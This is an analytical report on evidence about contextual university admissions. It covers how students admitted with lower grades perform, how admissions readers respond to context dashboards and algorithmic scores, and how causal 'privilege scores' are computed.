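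| Entry route | Students | Passed year 1 | Passed year 2 | Average mark in year 3 | First | First or upper second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General contextual offer | 2,012 | 93.2% | 92.2% | 59.0 | 28.8% | 83.2% |
| Contextual offer after a scheme | 399 | 96.2% | 95.3% | 61.0 | 34.2% | 90.0% |
| Near miss | 1,338 | 96.4% | 96.7% | 61.2 | 31.6% | 89.1% |
| Met standard offer | 7,643 | 96.4% | 97.0% | 63.0 | 51.3% | 93.7% |

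Boliver and Jones reasonably call the policy a success because contextual entrants did well in absolute terms. But each figure after the first year counts only students who had passed the year before, so the figures understate the difference between groups. By a rough calculation from the table, about 71% of general contextual entrants passed their first two years and then got at least an upper second, compared with 88% of students who met a standard offer and 83% of each of the other two groups.

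General contextual entrants did not catch up much. Their average mark was 4.5 points below that of standard entrants in the first year, 6.1 below in the second and 4.0 in the third, by which time some of the weakest students had left.

The most informative comparison is between the near misses and the general contextual entrants. None of the near misses had met the standard grades, whereas more than half of the general contextual entrants with A-levels had met or beaten them. Yet the near misses got better degrees, even after Boliver and Jones controlled for sex, ethnicity, year of entry and degree programme. Lower entry grades therefore cannot fully explain why general contextual entrants did worse. Boliver and Jones also found that standard entrants got slightly higher marks than contextual entrants at almost every level of entry grades, so disadvantaged students at Durham did not overtake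 classmates who had entered with equal grades.

The results of the near misses also weaken the "set up to fail" objection. These students came mostly from well-off areas, and a quarter had been to private schools. Durham admitted more than 1,300 of them with grades below its standard requirement, and 89% of those who reached the final year got good degrees. Even contextual entrants who were two or more grades short averaged marks of around 60, the usual boundary for an upper second. If AAB is enough preparation for a near miss from a well-off area, it is hard to argue that the grade alone sets Megan up to fail. Critics can still point to the higher failure rate among general contextual entrants, and students who drop out do lose money and confidence.

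### Strathclyde, Bristol, the LSE and Birmingham

The results from Strathclyde, in Glasgow, are less encouraging. *Tracking the Success of Contextual Offer Students* (Burns, Young and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,534 Scottish school-leavers who entered between 2015 and 2018. After adjusting for sex, ethnicity, faculty and year of entry, it found that contextual students had an estimated 62.2% chance of completing an honours degree within four years, compared with 77.4% for standard students. The chances of moving on after the first year were 82.7% for contextual students and 90.6% for standard students.

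The university's records did not include who had received a contextual offer, so the researchers inferred it. They counted students as contextual if they came from the two most deprived fifths of areas and had grades below the standard requirement when they applied. This definition leaves out students from deprived areas who met the requirement, and it puts 1,430 students from better-off areas who missed it in the standard group. The 15-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how students with contextual offers do overall. Some students who had not graduated within four years may have done so later.

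Burns and colleagues then tested the first prediction directly by comparing students from deprived and better-off areas while holding their school grades equal. As at Durham, the students from deprived areas did less well, with a 67.3% chance of completing on time, against 78.1% for the others.

Bristol reports almost no gap between contextual and standard offer holders. According to the Sutton Trust, the university's own monitoring since 2018 shows that 90.9% of contextual offer holders got a good degree, compared with 91.1% of standard offer holders. For continuing their studies, the figures were 94.7% for contextual offer holders and 95.4% for standard offer holders. These figures cover everyone in each group and are not adjusted for course or entry grades. Contextual students may have overcome lower grades, or most of them may have met the standard offer anyway. Bristol could help to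 settle this by publishing separate results for the students who needed the lower offer.

*Evaluating the Impact of Contextual Offers in a Highly Selective Institution* (Schulte and Benson-Egglenton, 2024) covers all 220 students who enrolled at the London School of Economics (LSE) with a contextual offer in 2022. Only 48 of them had missed the standard grade requirement. The LSE has so many strong applicants that its selectors mostly gave contextual offers to people who would have received an offer anyway. The lower requirement worked mainly by making applicants more willing to choose the LSE and by protecting those who fell a grade short. The paper reports "marginally lower" first-year outcomes for contextual entrants but gives no figures. Even exact figures would reveal little about the effect of lower entry grades, because nearly four in five of these students had the standard grades.

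The Birmingham study, by Nick Rowbottom, covers only accounting and finance students who had completed the university's access scheme and could enter with two grades below the standard requirement. Boliver and Jones report that these students did as well as other entrants. The Sutton Trust adds that they outperformed students with equivalent qualifications who had not taken part, especially in the first two years. This supports the first prediction, but only for people who had volunteered for extra work and passed. The scheme may have taught them useful skills or selected the most determined applicants.

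Glasgow's Top-Up programme for school pupils offers a slightly better comparison, because some entrants from the same schools had not completed it. Among students who entered between 2004 and 2013, 87.3% of those who completed Top-Up continued after their first year, compared with 85.5% of non-completers and 88.1% of students from a control group of schools. More than half of the completers came from the most disadvantaged postcodes, compared with a third of the control group, so it is impressive that their continuation rate was nearly as high. Durham's scheme entrants also did better than its general contextual entrants, despite having lower A-level grades on average. Some form of preparation probably helps, though none of these comparisons rules out the effect of motivation.

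### Why earlier studies disagreed

Early supporters of contextual offers relied on studies that found that entrants from state schools did better at university than privately educated entrants with the same grades. These included a study of Oxford students and one of medical schools across Britain. Other studies found the same advantage for students whose grades were well above their school's average. Supporters inferred that universities could lower their requirements for such applicants by a grade or two without lowering degree results.

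But Boliver and Jones also list studies that measured disadvantage by neighbourhood or family and found that disadvantaged students did worse than better-off students with equal grades. They list two pieces of research, one by England's former university funding council and one by the economist Claire Crawford and colleagues, as support for both this finding and the opposite one. So the disagreement seems to depend on how researchers measure disadvantage rather than on differences between their samples.

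Both findings make sense if schooling and poverty affect students in different ways. Small classes and close supervision can raise a private school pupil's A-level grades, but they end when the pupil leaves, whereas poverty often continues. Burns and colleagues cite research at an elite Scottish university which found that students from disadvantaged backgrounds were more likely to take jobs to support themselves or their families, and often struggled to feel that they belonged. A student who works 20 hours a week may get a lower mark than her ability would predict, even if her school grades measured that ability accurately.

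The two kinds of study also compare different people. Most pupils in England go to state schools, including many from comfortable families, so the state-school finding mainly compares private pupils with everyone else. It suggests that Megan will do better than Oliver's richer schoolmates who got the same grades, but the neighbourhood finding suggests that she will do worse than an AAB student from a state school in a prosperous suburb.

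### How large should the reduction be?

If a university cared only about predicting degree results, the school findings could justify lowering its required grades slightly for applicants from schools with weak results, but the neighbourhood findings could not justify lowering them at all for a poor postcode. At Strathclyde, each extra grade at Higher, the exam on which Scottish universities mostly base their offers, was associated with a 2.6% better chance of completing on time, while coming from a deprived area was associated with a 9.5% worse chance. Roughly, a student from a deprived area would need nearly four more grades, such as four As instead of four Bs, to have the same predicted chance as a student from a better-off area.

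Nobody proposes asking poor applicants for four extra grades. One good reason is that the university can help reduce part of the gap. If students fall behind because they work long hours, a bursary could help them, whereas a higher entry requirement would only keep them out. Another is that a university may lower its entry requirement because applicants deserve credit for what they have overcome. It should then accept that these students may get somewhat lower marks, and not promise that they will overtake everyone else.

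According to The Independent's *Lowering bar for disadvantaged students has failed to redress imbalance*, the Office for Students, England's regulator, complained in 2019 that top universities lowered their offers to disadvantaged applicants by only half a grade. It suggested that the most selective could accept BCC "without a marked fall in academic standards". The earlier research on BCC entrants fits this fairly well if standards mean completing the degree, but not if they mean getting a first or an upper second. The 80% completion rate covers BCC entrants from all backgrounds, so the rate for disadvantaged entrants would be lower if the gap at Strathclyde is typical.

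A university can also set minimum grades by starting from the outcome it is willing to accept. The Scottish report *Identifying minimum academic entry requirements for contextually disadvantaged applicants* (2017) uses the relationship between school grades and degree results to help universities set separate minimum requirements for disadvantaged applicants. The university decides what counts as success and how likely it should be, then finds the lowest grades at which past students succeeded at that rate. BCC might be enough for an 80% chance of completion, while a 75% chance of a good degree would require something closer to AAB. This makes the choice explicit, but the university still has to defend the percentage it picks.

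### Chile and Texas

Most of the British studies compare students admitted with an adjustment to their classmates. But a student deciding whether to accept a place has more reason to care whether accepting it would make her more likely to graduate than turning it down.

Two large studies of policies that favour pupils near the top of their own school come closer to answering this. Michela Tincani and colleagues studied Chile, and Sandra Black and colleagues studied Texas. Boliver and Jones, who cite both studies in their review, report that the policies were associated with increases in enrolment and graduation among disadvantaged students. Graduation would not have risen if the additional students had all dropped out. This makes the studies the best evidence against the claim that adjusted admission generally sets people up to fail. They don't test British contextual offers, though, and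 a pupil who comes top of a poor school may be better prepared than one who merely lives in a poor postcode.

In 2024 the Social Mobility Commission said that lowering entry grades "certainly helps a small number of people" but risked doing so at someone else's expense, according to Times Higher Education's *Be clear on contextual admissions policy, universities told* (2026). None of the British studies follows the applicants who were turned away. Those applicants lost little if most of them went to similar universities and did well, but data on admitted students can't show whether they did.

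### Missing students and missing data

The effect of larger grade reductions is also hard to predict because results are available only for students who were admitted. Selectors do not choose at random among applicants with low grades. If they admit those with excellent references or unusually good personal statements, those students may do better than a typical applicant with the same grades. Good results after a two-grade reduction therefore can't show that a four-grade reduction would work as well.

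The support that universities give contextual students also varies. Many selective universities were still developing it when Durham's 2018 to 2020 entrants arrived, and the Sutton Trust finds little evidence on which kinds work. The same student might pass at a university with good study-skills teaching and fail at one without it. Being admitted with an adjustment might also cause some of the difficulty, for example if students worry that their classmates think they don't deserve to be there. LSE's *Navigate Research Report* (2026) leaves open whether contextual students would have faced similar problems anyway.

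National data could help separate these explanations, but neither UCAS nor HESA, the agency that collects university statistics, records who entered on a contextual offer. Researchers have to rely on individual universities, which count different groups and report different outcomes. Universities with poor results also have less reason to publish them. In July 2026 Universities UK suggested that universities link each student's records from application to graduation. This would help, especially if every university also recorded whether the student had needed the grade reduction to get in.

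Some widely quoted figures are hard to interpret. Times Higher Education reports that Universities UK cites average earnings growth of 75% for graduates who had been eligible for free school meals and received contextual offers, compared with 26% for non-graduates. The difference may be a good argument for going to university, but it is weak evidence for contextual offers, because many of these graduates would have gone to another university without one.

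### What counts as success

Burns and colleagues doubt that it is fair for universities to expect equal outcomes from contextual students, who start with lower grades and may remain poorer throughout their degrees. They also consider fixed targets. At Strathclyde, 82.7% of contextual students move on to the second year, which is above the 80% benchmark from earlier research but below the university's own target of 90% to 95% for all students.

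In *UUK Contextual Admissions Guidance* (October 2026), Fryer, Deeks and colleagues at the University of Manchester imagine a university that finds students admitted with a two-grade reduction are slightly more likely to drop out in their first year. They use the case to argue that evaluating contextual admissions is far from a simple technical task.

Suppose 10% of students admitted with an adjustment drop out, compared with 7% of their classmates. The university could make the adjustment smaller, spend more on support, or accept three extra drop-outs per hundred because the other 90 stay, many of whom would otherwise have missed their place. To choose between these responses, it would need to know why the students left and what happened to them next, and to decide how much it values having admitted the other 90.

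TASO, a centre that studies what works in widening access to English universities, is trying to improve this kind of evaluation. On 23 November 2026 it named six partners: the LSE, the University of Nottingham, Middlesex University, Bath Spa University, Brighton and Sussex Medical School, and the Central School of Ballet. TASO and each partner will write a "theory of change", an account of how the policy is supposed to work, and use it to identify suitable outcome measures and the data needed to track them.

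It is hard to isolate the effect of a lower offer on how students perform, because universities combine lower offers with summer schools, guaranteed interviews and later support. Anna Zimdars, a professor working with TASO as a policy fellow, wrote in October that there is no single, bounded intervention to evaluate. If a student attends a summer school, gets a lower offer and then receives a bursary, her degree result reflects all three. TASO plans to publish recommendations and case studies, but the project is preparation for later evaluations and will not measure how students admitted with an adjustment perform.

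## What do selectors do when they are shown a score?

In holistic review, a reader who sees Megan's score is free to ignore it. Most experiments on what readers do with a score come from American colleges. Some use invented applications, which give the researchers full control, but no real applicant is affected. Others follow real admission cycles, over which the researchers have very little control.

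### The attribution error

People tend to explain what others do by their ability or character and to overlook their situation. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, or the fundamental attribution error. If Megan's expected B is in maths, a selector who makes this mistake will conclude that she is weaker at maths than an applicant with an A, without considering who taught her.

Experts make the mistake too, and a heavy workload probably makes it worse. Most American admissions readers review more than 100 applications a week in the busy season. Howell and colleagues add that colleges which use contextual information told the College Board they had no basic school profile for about a quarter of their applicants. Even readers who firmly believe in judging records in context may lack the information to do so for these applicants.

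### Invented applicants

In *Increasing Admission of Low-Income Students in Engineering*, Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues (2016) gave 311 admissions officers three invented applications each. All the applicants were white men who wanted to study engineering, so race, sex and subject could not affect the comparison. Every officer saw the parents' education and the school's size and graduation rate, enough to tell that one applicant came from a poor background. A random half also saw the school's average test scores, the number of advanced courses it offered, the share of its pupils on free or reduced-price lunches, and how the applicant ranked among his schoolmates.

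Officers with the fuller information were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to recommend the low-income applicant. Education Week reported the same gain in relative terms, as 26% to 28%. Together the figures imply that about half of the officers with the shorter file recommended him, compared with nearly two thirds of those with the fuller one. Both groups could tell that he was poor, so the difference seems to have come from the fuller file's detail about his school, which offered hardly any of the courses his rivals took.

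The same researchers found that officers differ a lot in how they use context. In related work that Bastedo and colleagues cite, 95% of officers said they practised holistic review, but only 29% read applications in light of the opportunities in the applicant's family, neighbourhood and school. Officers who took a holistic view were more likely to admit the low-income applicant, and those who worked at the college they had attended were less likely to. Bastedo, Bowman and Deane add in *The Surprising Factors that May Influence Holistic Admissions Decisions at Selective Colleges* that many applications never get a full holistic reading.

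A second experiment was less encouraging. In *Contextualizing the SAT*, Bastedo, Glasener and colleagues (2019) tested one kind of context, the median SAT scores at the applicant's school and in the applicant's zip code. They asked 321 officers to read four fictional applications, two from young women with poorly educated parents and two from young women whose parents had postgraduate degrees. A random half of the officers saw the medians. The researchers expected the medians to help the two disadvantaged applicants and make no difference to the other two.

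Showing officers the medians helped all the applicants by similar amounts. The estimated gains were 8 and 9 percentage points for the disadvantaged applicants and 11 and 5 points for the advantaged ones. These estimates are imprecise, and only two of the four are statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level, but they give no sign that the medians narrowed the gap between the two groups. The researchers suggest that officers may have given applicants credit for attending a school with high scores.

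A simpler explanation is that, in the version for the most selective colleges, both applicants looked good compared with their schools' medians. The disadvantaged applicant scored 200 to 240 points above her school's median in each section of the test, and the advantaged applicant scored 110 to 120 points above hers. The officers could also reward both, because they had no limit on how many applicants they could recommend. A better test would include someone like Oliver, whose grades are slightly below average for his school, to see whether officers also mark an applicant down.

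The researchers also varied the essays. In each pair, one applicant described a hardship, either growing up without a father while her mother worked long hours or having an alcoholic parent, and the other wrote about her interests. The hardship essays made no detectable difference to the recommendations. Officers may distrust stories they can't check, and these files had no reference letters to confirm them. If officers treat real applications the same way, an applicant can't rely on an essay as a substitute for a score.

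### Credit for disadvantage, discount for advantage

*How information about college applicants' socioeconomic context shapes their evaluation*, by Munguia Gomez, Levine and Phillips, pools 12 experiments, which they call "Adjusting for Dis/Advantage". Online participants rated a college applicant, learned that the applicant came from an advantaged or a disadvantaged background, and then rated the applicant again. Three of the experiments asked about admission, six about effort and eleven about talent.

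| Judgement | Background revealed | Raised rating | No change | Lowered rating | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Disadvantaged | 60% | 26% | 15% | +0.74 |
| Admission | Advantaged | 19% | 38% | 43% | −0.42 |
| Effort | Disadvantaged | 66% | 24% | 10% | +0.86 |
| Effort | Advantaged | 11% | 42% | 47% | −0.54 |
| Talent | Disadvantaged | 45% | 43% | 13% | +0.35 |
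| Talent | Advantaged | 14% | 55% | 31% | −0.22 |

More participants gave credit for disadvantage than took it away for advantage, but those who compensated for the applicant's background adjusted by about the same amount in either direction. When places are limited, raising Megan has the same effect as lowering Oliver's richer schoolmates, because only their relative positions matter, yet many people seem willing to do only the first.

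Participants also revised their view of the applicant's effort more than twice as much as their view of the applicant's talent. This suggests that people respond to a hard background mainly by giving the applicant credit for overcoming it, and less by deciding that the grades hide ability. The two are hard to separate completely, since a hard worker may also get a better degree. Ratings of how friendly and outgoing the applicant seemed hardly changed, so participants were not simply feeling kinder towards poor applicants.

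About one participant in seven marked the applicant down for admission after learning of a disadvantage. Some of them may have doubted that a weak school had prepared the applicant for college. Some of the evidence about degree results supports that doubt, but a college that introduces a score to widen access will not want its readers to use the score to mark applicants down.

### Old applications, read again

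The eight-university experiment by Bastedo and colleagues came much closer to real selection. Admissions staff re-read applications that their own universities had already decided on, some of them with the College Board's Environmental Context Dashboard attached. The researchers, several of whom worked for the College Board, left out applicants who were almost certain to be admitted or rejected. Most of the sample had a predicted chance of admission around 50%. At the most selective universities, no applicants had a chance that high, so the researchers took applicants from the waiting list.

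They then randomly assigned files to readers and randomly chose which of each reader's files would include the dashboard. Between half and about 90% of files had it, depending on the university. No reader got a file they had read the first time. Readers finished 18,286 of the 21,450 files (about 85%), and the analysis used those.

A simple comparison of admission rates with and without the dashboard would not have been much use, because a tool that helps disadvantaged applicants should hurt some of the others, and the two effects could cancel out. The researchers wanted to know whether admission depended more strongly on disadvantage when the reader could see the dashboard. They estimated

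log odds of admission = β₀ + β₁C + β₂D + β₃(D × C) + controls

The odds are the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection. C is the applicant's disadvantage percentile, which exists for every file even if the reader can't see it, and D is 1 if the file has the dashboard and 0 if it doesn't. The controls include test scores, sex, ethnicity, the reader and the original decision. β₁ measures how much readers favour disadvantaged applicants when the file has no dashboard, and β₃ measures how much the dashboard adds to this.

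On average, the dashboard did not raise disadvantaged applicants' chances. The estimate of β₃, expressed as a multiplier of the odds for each extra percentile, was 1.000. The dashboard made no difference to readers' ratings of applicants either. Howell and colleagues describe this experiment as confirming that context raised disadvantaged applicants' chances, which overstates the average result.

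Yet the same readers treated disadvantaged applicants noticeably better than the universities had in the official round. The table compares two otherwise similar applicants, one 50 percentiles more disadvantaged than the other. Its figures come from compounding the published multipliers.

| Reading | Multiplier per percentile | Odds for the more disadvantaged applicant, relative to the other |
|---|---|---|
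| Official decision | 1.006 | 1.35 times |
| Re-reading without the dashboard | 1.011 | 1.73 times |
| Re-reading with the dashboard | 1.009 | 1.57 times |

Bastedo and colleagues attribute the change to priming, in which drawing people's attention to something makes it count for more in their later judgements. All the readers first had a short orientation that stressed the importance of schools and neighbourhoods. They could then pick up signs of disadvantage from essays, references and their own knowledge of the school, even in files without the dashboard. The result also held for applications whose readers had taken part in both rounds, so staff turnover doesn't explain it.

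But the readers also knew that their decisions had no consequences. In the official round, admitting more poor students can mean spending more on financial aid and teaching support. Every reader had the orientation and none faced those costs, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the orientation and how much from the absence of costs. A university could measure the orientation's effect by giving it to a random half of its admissions staff before a real admission season.

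Priming may also have hidden some of the dashboard's effect. Someone who has just read ten files with dashboards will probably still be thinking about context when they read an eleventh without one. The experiment therefore tested the dashboard on readers who were already alert to context, and readers new to the tool might have gained more from it.

### Holistic colleges and unfamiliar schools

The effect averaged zero but differed between universities. At the four with a more holistic approach, an applicant 50 percentiles more disadvantaged had about 1.7 times the odds without the dashboard and 2.2 times with it. At the more formula-driven universities, the figure fell from about 1.6 to 1.3, a change that could easily be due to chance. Some staff said in a later survey that they had no way to fit the new data into their more formula-driven process, which could plausibly explain why the tool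 had no effect there.

The gain at the holistic universities is significant only at the 10% level, and the paper's main tables contain a dozen tests of this kind, so about one should reach that level by chance. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is slightly stronger, with an estimate roughly twice its standard error. However, all four holistic universities were private and admitted fewer than 20% of applicants. Their readers may have responded to the score because they used holistic review, or because very selective colleges have so many excellent applicants that little besides context distinguishes them.

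The dashboard's comparison of the applicant's SAT score with scores at the same school also mattered more when the reader didn't know the school. When a school often sent applicants to the university, readers already gave credit to those who had done better than their schoolmates, and the dashboard made no difference. For less familiar schools, readers gave this credit only when they had the dashboard. In those cases, each additional 100 points above the school's 75th percentile was associated with an increase of about 2 percentage points in the chance of admission.

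The dashboard mainly helped readers identify applicants from unfamiliar schools who scored far above their schoolmates. On the published estimates, an applicant had to beat the school's 75th percentile by about 190 points to be better off with the dashboard, and the average applicant from these schools beat it by 177. If a school's 75th percentile was 1050, an applicant with 1300 would gain and one with 1150 would lose. Information about school and neighbourhood disadvantage made no detectable difference for these applicants.

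### Real admission cycles

Mabel, Hurwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Can Standardizing Applicant High School and Neighborhood Information Help to Diversify Selective Colleges?*, studied 43 colleges that started using Landscape for real decisions. They compared each college's first cycle with the tool to the three cycles before it, covering more than 3.7 million applicants. The researchers' summary for Brookings, *Can better information on applicants' backgrounds increase socioeconomic diversity at selective colleges?*, reports that the chance of admission for applicants from the most disadvantaged backgrounds rose by five percentage points, or 25%, which implies a rise from roughly 20% to 25%.

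The admitted class changed less than this suggests, because most applicants to these colleges come from advantaged backgrounds. The colleges admitted 8.7% more applicants from the most disadvantaged third of backgrounds and 2.4% fewer from the least disadvantaged third. Unlike the officers in the simulations, the colleges' readers could not be lenient with every applicant.

The tool had a larger effect in real admissions than in the experiment, where nothing was at stake. This may be partly because adopting Landscape involved more than adding a page to each file. The College Board required training for everyone who used it, and gave colleges reports on how disadvantaged their past applicants, admitted students and entrants had been. The five points include the effects of the training and reports, whereas the experiment gave every reader the orientation and measured only what the dashboard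 added. The colleges had also volunteered, and some may already have been planning to admit more disadvantaged students. A comparison with earlier years can't separate the effect of such plans from that of the tool. All the researchers work or have worked for the College Board, though it had no editorial control over what they wrote.

Enrolment did not change. Suppose 1,000 people from the most disadvantaged backgrounds apply to a college, which used to admit 200 of them and now admits 250. If 80 enrol in both years, the share of admitted students who accept falls from 40% to 32%.

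Money is the most likely reason, since an offer is of little use to a student who can't afford to take it up. The colleges may also have made offers to the same people. A strong applicant from a poor neighbourhood who applied to five colleges using Landscape could get more offers than before, but could still accept only one.

At nine of the 43 colleges, the most disadvantaged applicants became 4 to 10 percentage points more likely to enrol. Most of these colleges used Landscape to help decide who got scholarships. This fits the explanation about money, but the researchers singled out the nine because enrolment had risen there, and a few of the 43 colleges would have seen a rise anyway. An increase of 10 points is also surprisingly large when only about a quarter of such applicants were admitted on average. Those colleges may have been recruiting harder or spending more on aid at the same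 time.

Enrolment did not rise under Landscape, but that result is not inevitable. Bastedo and colleagues cite evidence that enrolment of low-income students and students of colour rose substantially in Colorado after an earlier reform added contextual data to the admissions review.

### An algorithm's score in a live decision

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested a score that predicted admission rather than measuring disadvantage. During the 2022 admissions cycle at a highly selective American university, a statistical model estimated each applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions, and readers saw the estimate as a number from 1 to 10. A model trained this way may repeat past preferences for advantaged applicants, but the experiment still shows how experienced readers treated a computed score in real decisions.

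The university had stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic, and applications had gone up. It wanted a rough signal to help readers decide which files to look at early and avoid overlooking strong applicants. It did not use a score to admit or reject anyone automatically.

To avoid deliberately showing readers a bad score for some applicants, which would have been unethical, the researchers trained two models in the same way, one on a single year of applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, readers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Where the models disagreed, it was therefore a matter of luck whether an applicant got the more favorable score.

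The researchers define algorithmic sensitivity as the difference in an applicant's chance of admission when readers see the higher score rather than the lower one. If applicants had a 40% chance with the higher score and a 30% chance with the lower one, sensitivity would be 10 percentage points. The researchers found a sensitivity of 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1, and concluded that which score readers saw had little effect on their decisions.

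This university admitted only about 4% of the applicants the models disagreed on, so a difference of a percentage point or so matters more than it would if half were admitted. The estimate is a relative increase of about a tenth in the chance of admission, and the top of the interval is an increase of about a quarter. The experiment rules out the possibility that readers follow the score blindly, but it doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter to an applicant.

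The breakdown by size of disagreement also appears to contain a sign error. Among the 1,099 applicants whom the first model scored three points higher than the second, readers admitted 5.3% when they saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower one. The paper lists this as a negative effect of the higher score, although it is positive. The sign is also reversed in all the other rows for applicants whom the first model scored higher.

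With the signs corrected, a rough calculation shows no benefit from the higher score when the models differed by one point, but a rise in admissions from about 3.1% to 4.2% when they differed by two or more. That increase is more than two and a half times its standard error. However, the two-point cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, and the effect is reversed at a difference of five points. The conclusion that readers ignored which score an applicant was given by chance needs a fresh analysis before anyone relies on it.

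Even if the null result holds, readers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't distinguish between these explanations with their design. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, which is why they call the scores "consequential inputs". But that would happen even if nobody had looked at the scores, since the models were built to predict whom the university would admit.

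### Following, discounting and overriding

Lee and colleagues review research on how people respond to algorithms in other kinds of decisions. Nearly all of it predates 2025 and studied simpler tools than today's, and the findings are mixed. In laboratory studies, some people stopped relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperformed the human alternative. Others trusted an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a person, or missed errors they had the information to catch.

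Professionals were harder to sway, but they did not ignore scores. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. However, the judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. In a randomised trial of a different, pretrial tool, Imai and colleagues found that giving judges the score had little overall effect.

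The judges in Virginia overrode the score selectively, following it for some people and setting it aside for others. Many people would approve of their reason. In Kentucky, where a reform tied a recommended bail decision to the risk score, Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. These overrides widened the racial gap.

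In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that child welfare workers' judgement reduced the gap between Black and white children in the rate at which calls led to further investigation. The gap would have been 20% if the algorithm had decided alone, and the workers reduced it to 9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline workers there were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. These workers seem to have had other information good enough to reveal the mistake.

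Newer evidence from hiring is more worrying. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which biased recommendations from language models altered people's hiring decisions. A recommendation to hire someone is a much stronger prompt than a number from 1 to 10 that helps decide which file to open first. A recruiter reading a thin CV in little time also has less information to weigh against the recommendation than an admissions officer with essays, references and a school report.

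Together, the studies suggest that selectors use a score most when it gives them information they couldn't find in the file and their college lets them act on it. The dashboard's comparison of SAT scores met both conditions for applicants from unfamiliar schools. Selectors discount a score when they already know what it would add, or when a formula prevents them from using it. How they override it depends on what else they know and whom they are inclined to favour.

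Readers could override a contextual disadvantage score selectively by giving full credit for disadvantage to applicants they like and treating it as background for the rest. The experiments with online participants suggest another form of selective override, since many participants who would credit a poor applicant did not discount a rich one. Selectors would still need to watch for this if language models replaced the readers, though Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) found in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* that the models tended to favour low-income applicants.

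A fixed bonus would prevent selective override, but a college that wants to keep its readers' discretion can at least check how they use it. If it records the score each reader saw, it can compare decisions on applicants with similar records and equal scores across readers and groups. It could also repeat the eight-university experiment on its own files each summer, attaching the score to a random half, and discuss the results with its readers before new applications arrive.

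## Can a statistical model measure an individual's privilege?

A privilege score is a model's estimate of how much a protected attribute, such as gender or race, has raised or lowered a person's predicted outcome. In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025) make two predictions for the same person, one for the real world and one for a modelled "fair world" in which the attribute has no influence. The score is the real prediction minus the fair one.

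Suppose a university predicts each economics applicant's chance of getting at least an upper second. Its model gives Megan a chance of 0.45 in the real world and 0.58 in a world without the effects of gender, so her privilege score is 0.45 − 0.58 = −0.13. The negative score means that, if the model is right, the effects of gender on her education have lowered her chance by 13 percentage points. Her real-world forecast is still 0.45, so the score is not a reason to expect her to do better than the university predicts.

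### From a diagram to two predictions

The method starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. In Megan's case, arrows might run from gender to the maths mark and to taking further maths (an extra A-level), and from both of these to the degree result. The maths mark and further maths are then called mediators, because they lie between the attribute and the outcome. Another arrow might run straight from gender to the result, for example to represent biased marking. Age may also affect results, but gender doesn't affect age, so the method leaves age unchanged.

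In the fair world, no arrow carries an effect of gender to the result. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) want to remove indirect effects as well as direct ones, because they think many anti-discrimination laws require it. Others would remove only the paths they consider unfair. A university might, for example, keep the path through further maths because it regards taking the subject as the applicant's own choice.

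Nobody has data from a fair world, so researchers adjust real records to approximate it, a step they call warping. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) does this by preserving each person's rank within their own group. Men are the reference group and keep their real values. If Megan's maths mark of 62 is higher than the marks of 60% of women her age, and 66 is higher than the marks of 60% of men that age, her fair-world mark is 66. For a yes-or-no variable, the method adjusts a probability, so her 0 for further maths might become 0.4.

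The researchers adjust past students' outcomes in the same way, then train one model on the real records and another on the adjusted ones. The first model gives Megan 0.45 from her real record, and the second gives her 0.58 from her adjusted record.

Like Roemer's ranking within types, this approach treats unmeasured circumstances as merit. If Megan ranks below another woman because Megan's college had no maths teacher, she still ranks lower in the fair world.

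The score also depends on the choice of reference group. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker say that using women's values, or something in between, would be equally valid. With women as the reference, Megan's score would be close to zero and a man of the same rank would score about +0.13. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues for using the advantaged group, because a comparison with the average candidate can show a shift even when a decision used no protected information. The gap between Megan and the man is the same with either reference group, but the data can't show whether she lost 13 points or he gained them.

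To get a confidence interval, the researchers draw a random sample from the past records, with repeats allowed, and redo the whole calculation. They repeat this many times and take the range that holds, say, the middle 95% of the results. If the interval ran from −0.18 to −0.08, the university could be fairly confident that gender had counted against Megan. An interval from −0.31 to 0.05 would be consistent with anything from a large disadvantage to a slight advantage, which might justify a second reading of her file but hardly a lower offer. Even a narrow interval usually accounts only for chance variation in the data, not for the risk that the diagram is wrong.

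### Splitting the score

Bothmann and colleagues also divide the score into contributions from each mediator. They put fair-world values into the real-world model one at a time and see how the prediction changes. For Megan, the predictions might be:

| Further maths | Maths mark | Real-world model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| real value | real value | 0.45 |
| fair value | real value | 0.53 |
| real value | fair value | 0.48 |
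| fair value | fair value | 0.58 |

Adjusting further maths adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes after the mark, an average of 0.09. Adjusting the mark adds 0.03 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes after further maths, an average of 0.04. Averages over every possible order are called Shapley values, after a method in game theory for sharing out a joint gain. Megan's contributions are therefore −0.09 through further maths and −0.04 through the mark, a total of −0.13.

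They add up exactly because the fair-world model also gives 0.58 for her adjusted record. If it gave 0.62, her score would be −0.17, and the extra −0.04 would be an "intercept" that neither mediator explains. The intercept could come from direct discrimination or from an unmeasured mediator, such as careers advice.

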